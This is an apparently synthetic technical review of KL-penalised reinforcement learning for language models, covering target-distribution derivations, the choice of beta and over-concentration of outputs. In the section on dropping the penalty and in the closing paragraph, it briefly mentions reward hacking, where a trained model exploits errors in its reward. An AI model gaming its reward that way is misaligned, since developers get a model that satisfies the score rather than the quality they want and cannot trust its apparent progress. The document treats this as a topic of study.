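# Reward Misspecification and Over-Concentration in KL-Regularised Training of Language Models

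## Training a language model against a reward with a KL penalty

Developers usually finish training a language model with reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to prompts, a scoring procedure grades them, and each update makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Many developers add a KL penalty, which grows as the model drifts from its starting point. If the penalty is weak, the trained model may over-concentrate, giving the same handful of answers nearly every time even when many others would be equally good. Errors in the score can cause this, but the mathematical form of the training objective can also cause it when the score has no errors.

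### Outputs and rewards

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over all possible outputs for each prompt, and Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) analyse it in that form in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. Papers on reinforcement learning call the model being trained the "policy". The reference model is the model as it was before reward training.

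The reward is a number assigned to each output. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), it comes from a reward model, a second network trained on comparisons. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method. Annotators pick the better of two answers to the same prompt, and the network learns scores whose differences predict those choices. Under the standard assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that answer a beats answer b is 1/(1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b))). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Only differences matter, so adding 10 to every score changes no prediction. The comparisons can also come from a model. For the helpfulness reward model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek used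 one of its earlier models to compare the answers and kept 66,000 pairs after discarding those with no clear winner.

For mathematics and code, developers can often use a cheaper source of reward called a verifier, a program that compares the final answer with the known one or runs the submitted code against tests. Training with these rewards is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) uses a typical rule, which gives 1 to an output that contains the correct final answer and 0 to any other. *DAPO* (2025), an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives 1 or −1. Large projects combine rules with learned rewards. In its last stage of training, DeepSeek used rules for reasoning problems and reward models for general requests, and the training pipeline in *GLM-5* (2026) combines rules with two kinds of learned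 reward. Whatever its source, the number is a proxy reward, which stands in for the true reward, the quality the developers actually want.

### The objective

For a given prompt, training tries to maximise

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where π is the model in training, π_ref is the reference model and r(y) is the reward for output y. The first term is the average reward over the model's own outputs. The second is the penalty. Its weight β is the KL temperature, and Korbak and colleagues read it as a rate of exchange: it fixes how much extra reward justifies a given departure from the reference model.

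The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution lies from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two models agree everywhere and positive otherwise. Suppose a prompt has just two possible outputs, A and B, and the reference model gives each 50%, while the trained model gives them 90% and 10%. With natural logarithms, the divergence from the trained model to the reference is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. Swapping the two models gives 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. The objective uses the version with the trained model first, called the reverse KL; the other is the forward KL. If the trained model dropped B altogether, the forward KL would be infinite, but the reverse KL would be only ln 2, about 0.69. A reverse KL penalty therefore stays finite even when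 the trained model drops an output completely.

Entropy measures how spread out a single distribution is:

$$H(p) = -\sum_y p(y) \log p(y)$$

The entropy is ln 2, or 0.69, for the 50/50 reference model and 0.33 for the 90/10 model. Its exponential is easier to interpret because it gives the effective number of outputs, which is e^0.69 = 2 for the reference model and e^0.33, or about 1.4, for the 90/10 model. *Tmax* (2026), a recipe for training agents that work in a computer terminal, applies the same formula to the variety of training tasks. Its dataset is spread almost evenly over nine subject areas, so the effective number of areas is 8.97, compared with about 1.3 for an older dataset, SWE-Smith.

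Now let output A earn a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0.

| Trained model (A/B) | Average reward | Reverse KL | Entropy | Objective at β = 1 | Objective at β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 90/10 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.532 | 0.900 |
| 99/1 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.353 | 0.989 |

At β = 1, moving from 90/10 to 99/1 increases the penalty by more than it increases the expected reward. At β = 0.001, the penalty is negligible and the objective keeps rising as the probability of B approaches zero. Real outputs run to thousands of tokens, so their probabilities under the reference model are tiny and the KL can grow far beyond 0.69. Putting all the probability on one output to which the reference model gives probability e^−100 incurs a penalty of 100β. At β = 0.001 this is 0.1, which is still a weak restraint against a reward of 1.

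*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, gives the usual argument for the penalty, which is that it keeps the model's outputs close to the reward model's training data and to language known to be reasonable. Without the penalty, training can collapse onto a narrow set of high-scoring responses that exploit the reward model's errors.

β has a near namesake. The sampling temperature is a setting for generating text: it sharpens or flattens the token probabilities at the moment of drawing from them, and leaves the model's parameters alone. At a sampling temperature of 0.5, a 90/10 choice between two tokens becomes roughly 99/1; at 1 it stays as it was. β acts only during training, through the objective. Since training also involves generating text, a single run has both settings. DeepSeek trained with β = 0.001 and a sampling temperature of 1, then lowered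 the temperature to 0.7 in the last stage because higher values gave incoherent text. *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a run at a sampling temperature of 0.9 with β at zero. The letter itself is no guide: the β = 2 in *GLM-5* is a cut-off for discarding unreliable tokens and has nothing to do with a KL penalty.

### How training raises the probability of good outputs

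Nobody can list all possible outputs, so training works from samples. In policy-gradient methods, the model writes several answers, and each update raises the log-probability of the tokens in answers whose reward is above a baseline and lowers it for the rest, in proportion to the difference, called the advantage. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older standard, usually gets its baseline from a second network that predicts the expected reward. It also clips the update, which removes the incentive to move a token's probability further once it has changed by more than a set fraction, often 20%. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) keeps the clipping and drops the second network. It samples a group of answers to the same question, 16 in DeepSeek's case, and computes each advantage as the reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of 16 answers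 are correct, each correct one has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are correct, every advantage is zero, so the rewards for that question don't change the model.

The penalty also has to be estimated from samples. The basic estimate takes an output the model has just written and subtracts its log-probability under the reference model from its log-probability under the model being trained. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), PPO implementations traditionally subtract the penalty from the reward, while GRPO adds it to the loss. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that GRPO's usual version yields a biased gradient, so a run can include a KL penalty without optimising the objective above.

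### Pass@1 and pass@k

Pass@1 is the chance that one sampled answer is correct, averaged over a set of problems. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. For a single problem with success rate p and independent samples, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A problem that the model solves one time in ten therefore has a pass@8 of 57%.

Pass@1 and pass@k together show how a model's successes are spread across problems. A model that solves every problem half the time and a model that always solves the same half of the problems both have a pass@1 of 50%, but pass@8 is 99.6% for the first and 50% for the second. Actual results tend to lie between these extremes. *Tmax* reports eight attempts by Gemini-3-Flash-Preview, a Google model, at each of 250 terminal tasks, with a pass@1 of 49%, a pass@4 of 57% and a pass@8 of 60%. If the model had had a 50% chance of solving each task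 on every attempt, pass@8 would have been above 99%, so it must have solved most of these tasks either reliably or almost never. A model that loses its alternative approaches during training can improve on pass@1 while its pass@k stays flat or falls, so researchers often use the two measures as a rough gauge of lost variety. The gauge is indirect because it counts correct answers and ignores whether they differ.

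### The values of β in use

Early practice was to vary β during training. According to Lambert's *Lecture 10*, from a 2026 course on post-training, the first RLHF work on language models, in 2019, set a target for the KL and used a controller that raised or lowered β by at most 2% at a time to keep the KL at that target. Small constants have since replaced the controller. Lambert cites 0.05 in open-instruct, a public training codebase. An early default for GRPO was 0.04, and DeepSeek chose 0.001, which *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) describes as commonly used.

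These values of β are hard to compare across papers because the penalty's effect depends on β relative to the spread of rewards. A verifier that gives rewards of 1 or −1 has twice the spread of one that gives 1 or 0. GRPO also divides the rewards by their standard deviation but leaves the penalty undivided. In the example with 4 correct answers out of 16, a β of 0.001 therefore has the same effect as about 0.0004 with undivided rewards. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the current model every 400 steps in a first run of 10,400 steps, so the penalty kept the model close to its recent versions and only loosely close to the original model.

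Many recipes for reasoning models now set β to zero. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* gives the fullest justification. A learned reward model is accurate only near the outputs it saw in training, so there is reason to keep the policy close to them. A rule-based verifier doesn't have this limit, so the penalty can be dropped, which saves the memory and computation the reference model would need and may improve results. *DAPO* drops the penalty because a model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point anyway. The *GLM-5* team dropped it from their reasoning stage "to accelerate RL improvement". *iGRPO* (2026) reports a sweep over small values of β in which the penalty brought only marginal gains, too small to justify the overhead. Lambert adds the Kimi models from Moonshot AI, whose recipes from K2 to K3 have no reference model, and *Tmax*. In *Tmax*,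 a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the final recipe omitted it.

Most of these reasons concern the accuracy of the reward, or the cost and speed of training. They do not address whether the penalty was also keeping the outputs varied. The argument from verifiers also does not apply to every run that now omits the penalty. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), another language model provided the reward for training a proof-checking model by grading each attempt on a four-step scale, and β was still zero. Ackermann and colleagues accept that the penalty slows training and may not improve performance, but warn that when the grader is a reward model or a language model, dropping the penalty risks reward hacking, in which the trained model exploits errors in the reward.

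Direct comparisons of β values do not settle on one answer. Lambert shows a run of about a million episodes at β = 0 in which the KL rose and then merely wandered, a shape Lambert calls healthy. Others fared worse:

- *Localizing Credit at the Divergence* (2026) reports that β = 0 led to repetitive trailing tokens on long mathematics problems by step 1,200, while 0.01 held the model too close to its base. The final choice was 0.001.
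- In *PrAg-PO* (2026), 0.04 delayed the collapse of a GRPO run but gave much lower accuracy than the method the paper proposes.
- *Few-Shot Vision-Language Reasoning for Satellite Imagery via Verifiable Rewards* (2025) found 0.001 slightly better than 0.04 on three of four measures. Oddly, the stronger penalty was the unstable one, with a stretch of about 200 steps of long and often nonsensical answers.
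- *APO* (2025), on models that handle images and text, reports faster early gains on reasoning without the penalty, then a decline, and worse scores on general benchmarks throughout.
- For agents that operate graphical interfaces, *GUI-Libra* (2026) reports that removing the penalty cut entropy sharply and made offline test scores a poorer guide to success on live tasks.

Most of these are side experiments in papers about something else, on one or two models each, and none isolates the cause of the collapse. They suggest that the useful range of β is narrow and depends on the task, which may be why some teams have gone back to varying β within a run. *ReToolSQL* (2026), on models that write database queries, reports that entropy fell from about 0.40 to 0.10 within 40 steps at β = 0. Starting β at 0.005, then lowering it to 0.001 at step 40 and to zero at step 80, slowed the fall, and accuracy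 kept improving well after the first run had levelled off.

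## The optimal output distribution at each KL temperature

With only two outputs, we can find the best trained model by trying a few splits. In the earlier example at β = 1, the objective peaks at 0.620, when A has about 73% of the probability and B has 27%. A language model can write far too many texts to search this way, but a short formula gives the exact optimum.

### Deriving the target distribution

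Suppose for now that training can produce any distribution at all. Write the objective for one prompt as a single sum and take out a factor of −β:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y)\left[\log \pi(y) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y) - \frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right]$$

The last two terms in the bracket are the logarithm of π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β), with a minus sign in front. These products are positive but do not add up to 1. Dividing each by their total, Z, turns them into a probability distribution, the target distribution:

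$$\pi^*_\beta(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Putting this back into the objective gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*_\beta)$$

The first term does not depend on the trained model. The second is zero when the trained model equals the target and negative otherwise. The target is therefore the only maximiser, and maximising the objective is the same as minimising the reverse KL to the target. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, adds that this equivalence still holds when the model can reach only some distributions. Among those, the one with the smallest reverse KL to the target maximises the objective.

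The identity holds in the two-output example. At β = 1, Z is (e + 1)/2, or about 1.86, and its logarithm is 0.620. The reverse KL between the 90/10 model and the 73/27 target is 0.088. Subtracting this from 0.620 gives 0.532, which matches the value in the earlier table.

This divergence is easy to confuse with the penalty because both are reverse KLs. The penalty measures the distance to the reference model, while this divergence measures the distance to the target, which training as a whole reduces.

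### The target as a Bayesian posterior

Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian updating. Bayesian inference starts from a prior distribution, weights each possibility by how well it fits the evidence, and rescales the result into a posterior. Here the reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the weight, and the target is the posterior.

When β = 1 and the reward r is the log probability that a text is inoffensive, the target is literally a Bayesian posterior. Since exp(r) is the probability that the text is inoffensive, Bayes' rule gives the reference model's distribution over texts, conditioned on the text being inoffensive. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) uses the same construction but conditions on the response earning positive feedback.

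The derivation by Korbak and colleagues requires rewards that are never positive, because a probability cannot exceed 1. If the reward has a maximum, subtracting that maximum from every reward meets this requirement without changing the target.

A small β is harder to justify. Dividing the reward by 0.001 multiplies the log-evidence by 1,000, which treats one reward model's score as if 1,000 independent judges had agreed on it. The Bayesian reading explains the form of the target but does not justify that much confidence, and Korbak and colleagues concede that it offers little guidance on choosing settings such as β.

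*What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) describes the same formula in non-Bayesian terms, as logarithmic opinion pooling, which merges distributions by a weighted geometric average. Here the reference model has weight 1, and a distribution proportional to exp(r) has weight 1/β.

The Bayesian view is useful in practice because of the distinction Korbak and colleagues draw between defining a target distribution and approximating it. Either step can fail on its own. Training can produce a distribution narrower than the target, but the target itself can also be narrow, and we can tell when it is from the formula alone.

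### The odds between two outputs

Z is a sum over every possible text, so nobody can compute it directly for a real model. GX-Chen and colleagues get round this by comparing two outputs, a and b, so that Z cancels:

$$\frac{\pi^*_\beta(a)}{\pi^*_\beta(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)} \times \exp\left(\frac{r(a) - r(b)}{\beta}\right)$$

If two outputs have equal reference probabilities and a reward gap of 0.1, the Bradley-Terry model implies that annotators prefer the higher-reward output 52.5% of the time, which is odds of e^0.1, or about 1.1 to 1. The optimal distribution has the same odds at β = 1. At β = 0.001, those odds are raised to the power of 1,000, which gives e^100, or about 2.7 × 10^43 to 1.

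Each additional 2.3β of reward multiplies an output's probability relative to another output's by ten. At β = 0.04 this takes a reward difference of 0.092, but at β = 0.001 it takes only 0.0023, and few learned rewards can be accurate to the third decimal place.

When two answers have equal rewards, the exponential factor is 1, so their odds match those under the reference model at every β. GX-Chen and colleagues checked this in a small simulation, where one of two equally rewarded answers was 15 times as likely as the other both before and after training. Lowering β therefore does not raise the probability of a rare correct answer relative to a common one.

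When both the rewards and the reference probabilities differ, there can be one value of β at which two outputs tie:

$$r(b) - r(a) = \beta\left[\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)\right]$$

Above that value of β, the output with the higher reference probability is more likely, and below it, the one with the higher reward is. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this on a distribution over 100 tokens with two reward peaks, at 0.75 and 1.0. The lower peak was more likely under the reference model, with a log-probability of −4.05 against −5.95. According to the formula, the two peaks should be equally likely at β = 0.132, and in the simulation the higher peak did become the more likely one between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

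The reference term can be very large for long answers. If two 1,000-token answers differ by 0.1 in average log-probability per token under the reference model, they differ by 100 in total. Offsetting that difference takes a reward advantage of 0.1 at β = 0.001 and 4 at β = 0.04, but the largest possible advantage is 1 when a verifier gives rewards of 0 and 1.

The odds formula also holds for a group of outputs if they all earn the same reward. The group then behaves like a single output whose reference probability is the sum of its members' reference probabilities.

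### An example with three outputs

Suppose a prompt has three possible outputs, or three groups of outputs, called A, B and C. A has a reference probability of 0.10 and a reward of 1.0. B has a probability of 0.45 and a reward of 0.9, and C has a probability of 0.45 and a reward of 0. B is nearly as good as A and much more common, while C is a failure.

At β = 1, the unnormalised weights are 0.10 × e^1 = 0.272 for A, 0.45 × e^0.9 = 1.107 for B and 0.45 for C. They sum to 1.829, so A's share is 0.272/1.829, or about 0.15. The same calculation gives the other rows.

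| β | A | B | C | Average reward | Effective number of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.100 | 0.450 | 0.450 | 0.51 | 2.58 |
| 1 | 0.149 | 0.605 | 0.246 | 0.69 | 2.54 |
| 0.1 | 0.377 | 0.623 | under 0.0001 | 0.94 | 1.94 |
| 0.0665 | 0.500 | 0.500 | under 0.0001 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.9998 | 0.0002 | under 0.0001 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

As β falls from 1 to 0.1, the probability of C drops almost to zero, which accounts for most of the gain in average reward. A and B are equally likely at β = 0.1/ln 4.5, or about 0.066. As β falls further, the probability of B also drops towards zero, but the average reward rises only from 0.95 to 1.00, while the effective number of outputs halves.

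The effective number falls to 1.94 and then rises to 2.00 at the tie, so two target distributions with nearly the same entropy can differ in which output is most likely.

The optimum at β = 0.01 gives B almost no probability even if the reward is correct and A is only slightly better than B. Korbak and colleagues similarly note that, with no KL penalty, if one output has the highest reward, the optimum puts all its probability on that output, even when the reward captures human preferences perfectly.

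If B's reward rises from 0.9 to 1.0, as it would under a verifier that both answers pass, the odds of A to B stay at 10 to 45 for every β. At β = 0.01, the target then puts 18% of its probability on A and 82% on B, whereas with B's reward at 0.9 it put nearly all of it on A. A small gap in reward between two good outputs therefore changes the target greatly at β = 0.01 but only slightly at β = 1.

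### Rewards of 0 and 1

Dymetman works out the case of a verifier that gives 1 to valid outputs and 0 to the rest. Let q be the share of valid outputs under the reference model. The valid outputs form one group and the invalid outputs another, so the valid share under the target, μ, is

$$\mu = \frac{q\, e^{1/\beta}}{(1-q) + q\, e^{1/\beta}}$$

In terms of odds, the target multiplies the odds of a valid output by e^(1/β). Turning the formula round gives the β that produces a chosen share:

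$$\beta = \frac{1}{\log \frac{\mu}{1-\mu} + \log \frac{1-q}{q}}$$

The β needed for 90% valid outputs depends heavily on the share of valid outputs the reference model already produces. Dymetman computes it for shares of 10%, 50% and 90%, and the same formula applies to a harder problem that the reference model solves once in a thousand attempts.

| Valid share at the start | β for a 90% valid target | KL from the reference model at 90% | KL at 100% |
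|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.110 | 5.89 | 6.91 |
| 10% | 0.228 | 1.76 | 2.30 |
| 50% | 0.455 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| 90% | infinite (no change needed) | 0 | 0.11 |

Dymetman concludes that β is a poor setting to hold fixed when comparing models, because the same β corresponds to different goals for a weak model and a strong one. Dymetman instead proposes choosing μ, estimating q from a batch of the reference model's answers, and computing β from μ and q.

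The same problem occurs within a single run, because q varies across prompts and a run normally uses one β. At β = 0.455, a prompt that starts at q = 50% reaches 90%, one that starts at 10% reaches only 50%, and one that starts at 0.1% stays below 1%.

These differences are negligible at commonly used values of β. With β = 0.04, the target distribution puts more than 99.99% of its probability on valid outputs, even for a problem that the reference model solves once in a million attempts. Lowering β to 0.001 can hardly improve on that. The exact optimum for 0/1 rewards therefore does not explain why some runs with a verifier learned much less at 0.04 than at smaller values. The cause must lie in how training reaches the optimum or in the penalty that the code actually applies.

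### The filtered model as the limit

As β falls, μ approaches 1 and the probability of invalid outputs approaches 0, while the relative odds of the valid outputs stay the same. In the limit, the distribution is the filtered model, in which each valid output has its reference probability divided by q and each invalid output has probability 0.

Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, proved that the target converges to this model. They also argue that it is the right goal for training, because of all the distributions that never give an invalid answer it is the closest to the reference model. The reason is a short identity. For any distribution π that produces only valid outputs, with f for the filtered model,

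$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, f) + \log \frac{1}{q}$$

The KL of every such distribution is log(1/q) for dropping the invalid outputs, plus a positive term if the odds among the valid ones change. The second term is zero only for the filtered model. For a problem with a 10% starting rate, the filtered model's KL is 2.3, so at β = 0.001 it scores about 0.998 on the objective. A repetitive model that always gives one correct answer scores 0.900 if that answer has the reference probability of e^−100 used earlier.

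Dymetman's limit theorem sets out in which senses the target converges:

- The probability of each single output converges to its value in the filtered model.
- The total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of outputs, equals 1 − μ and goes to zero.
- The forward KL, from the filtered model to the target, equals −log μ and also goes to zero.
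- The reverse KL, from the target to the filtered model, is infinite at every positive β.

At 90% validity, for example, the total variation distance is 0.10 and the forward KL is 0.105, while the reverse KL is infinite.

The reverse KL is infinite because it divides by the filtered model's probability for each output, which is zero for invalid outputs. Any positive probability on an invalid output therefore makes the sum infinite. Standard language models give every token a positive probability at every step, so they give every text a positive probability, including invalid ones. A model with a billionth of its probability on invalid outputs and a model with half its probability there are both infinitely far from the filtered model, so the divergence cannot rank them and is useless as a training objective.

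The usual objective avoids this because its target gives invalid outputs nonzero probability at every positive β. The penalty for an error still grows as β falls. Moving 1% of the probability from valid to invalid outputs lowers the expected reward by 0.01, which adds 0.01/β to the reverse KL to the target, or 10 units at β = 0.001.

Setting β to exactly zero is different from letting it approach zero. With no penalty, every distribution that produces only valid outputs scores 1, whether it repeats one answer or keeps them all, so the filtered model and the repetitive model in the example above are equally good. Kruszewski and colleagues note that the objective then does nothing to preserve variety, and which of the tied distributions a run reaches depends on the path of training. This applies to many of the recipes that drop the penalty.

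### Why a low β need not mean a narrow optimum

Suppose a prompt has 100 valid outputs with a reference probability of 0.1% each, and invalid outputs account for the other 90%. At β = 0.001 the target has 1% on each valid output, so the effective number of outputs is 100, and it is still 100 at β = 0.000001.

If the reward of one valid output rises by 0.01, perhaps from a small formatting bonus, then at β = 0.001 that output becomes e^10, or about 22,000, times as likely as each of the others and has 99.6% of the probability. At β = 0.04 the same bonus raises its share only from 1% to about 1.3%. A low β produces a narrow optimum when good outputs differ in reward, but a correct 0/1 verifier gives them all the same reward.

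With a correct 0/1 reward, the optimum also cannot lower pass@k on training problems. It raises the probability of every valid output by the same factor, μ/q, so the chance of at least one success in k attempts rises for every k. Dymetman notes that trained models sometimes do worse than their base models at large k. On training problems, such a drop would have to come from something other than the exact optimum of this objective.

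GX-Chen and colleagues seem to disagree, concluding in the ICLR 2026 version of their paper that low β and equal verifiable rewards tend to produce targets concentrated on a single high-reward region. Their mathematics is the same as Dymetman's, but they judge the target by a different standard, which is that every high-reward output should have a high probability. A target that keeps the reference model's odds fails that standard whenever those odds are lopsided.

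If a prompt has only two correct answers, with reference probabilities of 10% and 0.01%, the target distribution at a low β gives them 99.9% and 0.1%. GX-Chen and colleagues would count this as collapse, but for Kruszewski and colleagues it is the ideal result. The rare answer is ten times as likely as it was under the reference. The objective has removed the wrong answers but kept the 1,000-to-1 ratio between the correct ones. Making the two answers equally likely would require changing the reward.

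### The optimum under a forward-KL penalty

Some developers penalise the forward KL instead. GX-Chen and colleagues derive the optimum for that case:

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\beta\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - r(y)}$$

Here Λ is a number above the highest reward, set so that the probabilities add up to 1. The formula assumes that the reference model gives some probability to an output with the highest reward. Outputs with equal rewards again keep their reference odds. At low β, unequal rewards change the odds much less, because the reward now enters through a fraction rather than an exponential.

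In the A, B, C example at β = 0.01, the forward penalty puts 95.1% of the probability on A, 4.5% on B and 0.4% on C, while the reverse penalty puts 99.98% on A. The forward penalty does not always favour the common answer, B, more than the reverse penalty does. At β = 0.1, it puts 57% on A, compared with 38% under the reverse penalty, and 4.4% on the failure, C, compared with less than 0.01%.

For 0/1 rewards, *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the valid share in closed form:

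$$\mu = \frac{1 - \beta + \sqrt{(1-\beta)^2 + 4\beta q}}{2}$$

When β is small, the share of valid outputs under the forward penalty is close to 1 − β(1 − q). From a starting share of 50% at β = 0.1, the forward penalty gives 95.2% valid outputs and the reverse penalty gives 99.995%. The paper objects to both penalties because neither optimum is ever fully correct. That is true at every positive β, but the shortfall under the reverse penalty is negligible at the values in use.

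The forward case matters because it may include GRPO, whose usual penalty has a biased gradient. GRPO's code averages π_ref/π − log(π_ref/π) − 1 over sampled answers, and Vojnovic and Yun show that the gradient of this expression matches that of the forward KL (which they call "reverse"; usage varies). Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, report similar mistakes in several open-source projects. Dymetman therefore overstates the match when he describes GRPO as optimising exactly the reverse-KL objective.

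Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, its effective β also changes as the model improves. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) finds that, under mild assumptions, GRPO's success rate settles at a fixed point above the reference model's rate. Dymetman's formula for μ does not predict this fixed point.

The result about equal rewards holds more generally. Vojnovic and Yun find that GRPO's stationary distribution multiplies each reference probability by a factor that depends on the output's expected advantage. Outputs with equal rewards have equal advantages, so they keep their reference odds. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) reports a simulation with 100 actions and two separate rewarded regions, in which GRPO kept both regions at every positive β tested.

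## Which distribution is intended, and what counts as over-concentration

Over-concentration means putting much more probability on a few outputs than the intended distribution does. The target distribution is determined by the reward, the reference model and β, so we can't use it to determine what the developers intended. The intended distribution depends on what the prompt is for. A model should give the same answer to a sum every time, but its answers should vary when a user asks it to roll a die.

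### Four candidates on three prompts

The literature contains at least four candidates for the intended distribution:

- The single best output gets all the probability.
- The filtered model drops the failures and keeps the reference model's odds among the rest.
- Every good output gets the same probability. GX-Chen and colleagues adopt this standard when they aim for "uniform coverage over all reward modes".
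- Each answer gets a probability equal to the share of people who prefer it. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call this preference matching.

Suppose a user asks what 17 × 24 is, asks for a random digit, or asks whether tea is nicer than coffee. The reference model gives the correct product, 408, 60% of the time and otherwise answers 398. It overuses the digit 7 and strongly favours tea. Human raters pick 408 over 398 in 95% of comparisons and pick 398 by mistake in the rest. They have no preference among digits, and 70% of them prefer tea.

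| Intended distribution | 17 × 24 | Random digit | Tea or coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Reference model) | 408: 60%, 398: 40% | 7: 40%, others 6.7% each | 90/10 |
| Single best output | 408: 100% | any one digit: 100% | 100/0 |
| Filtered model | 408: 100% | 7: 40%, others 6.7% each | 90/10 |
| Equal probability | 408: 100% | 10% each | 50/50 |
| Preference matching | 408: 95%, 398: 5% | 10% each | 70/30 |

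Three of the four candidates agree on the sum. The fourth, preference matching, would copy the raters' mistakes and give a wrong answer one time in twenty. Xiao and colleagues avoid this by requiring matching only for prompts with no single correct answer.

The random digit example rules out the single best output, because a constant digit isn't random. It also counts against the filtered model, because all ten digits pass the check, so filtering removes nothing and the bias towards 7 remains. Preference matching gets the right result only because the raters are indifferent between digits. If they felt that 7 looked more random than 0, the bias would return.

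All four candidates differ on tea and coffee, and no calculation can choose between them. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two aims that apply here. Under distributional pluralism, the model is as likely to give each answer as a chosen population is, which suits simulated surveys. Under Overton pluralism, the model presents all the reasonable answers, which it can do by combining them in one response. A model that always gave the same fair summary of the case for each drink would meet the second aim.

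Researchers do not always distinguish the two aims. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reclassifies one project from distributional to Overton pluralism because the project targeted the range and validity of the answers rather than their frequencies.

Sorensen and colleagues also list problems with matching a population. It is unclear whose opinions a general chatbot should match, a common opinion may be harmful, and randomness is undesirable when developers need tight control over behaviour.

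A fifth candidate makes each output's probability proportional to its reward. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes an objective with this optimum. When every reward is 0 or 1, this is the same as equal probability over the outputs with reward 1. In the earlier three-output example, with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0, the probabilities are 53%, 47% and 0%.

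### What counts as a different output

The table treats "408" as one output, but a model can write that answer in thousands of ways. Giving every correct text equal probability would be a poor goal because long texts far outnumber short ones, so nearly all the probability would go to rambling answers that end in 408. Equal probability makes sense as a goal only after someone has grouped the texts into answers, methods or opinions.

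Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) choose the grouping by task type in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*. Their eight categories include questions with one correct answer, random generation, problem-solving, creative writing, and advice or opinions. Two solutions to a maths problem should share a final answer but may usefully differ in strategy. Two stories should differ in plot or setting, not just in vocabulary.

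They checked the scheme with 22 annotators, who judged 105 pairs of responses from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Half the annotators saw the definition for the relevant category, and the other half decided unaided whether the two responses were meaningfully different. The two groups' majority verdicts correlated at 0.90. Verdicts from language models given the category definitions correlated with the unaided group's at 0.90 to 0.94. A standard measure based on numerical representations of the texts reached about 0.8, and one based on shared vocabulary reached about 0.65. The study was small and left out the maths category because the annotators did not know enough maths.

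Over-concentration therefore depends on the prompt, how outputs are grouped and the intended distribution. A simple measure is the model's total probability on the few answers it favours most, minus their total intended probability. This excess is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 for a model that always answers 7 to the digit request, and 1 − 1 = 0 for one that always answers 408 to the sum. How large the excess must be to count as "much more" is a matter of judgement.

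### Why a perfect reward can still cause collapse

Korbak and colleagues argue that collapse, where a trained model keeps repeating itself, is a separate problem from errors in the reward. Without a KL penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, even if the reward is perfect and training explores every possible text. They also claim that developers would not want a model to produce only that text, even if it really is the best. They accept that reward hacking and poor exploration make collapse worse.

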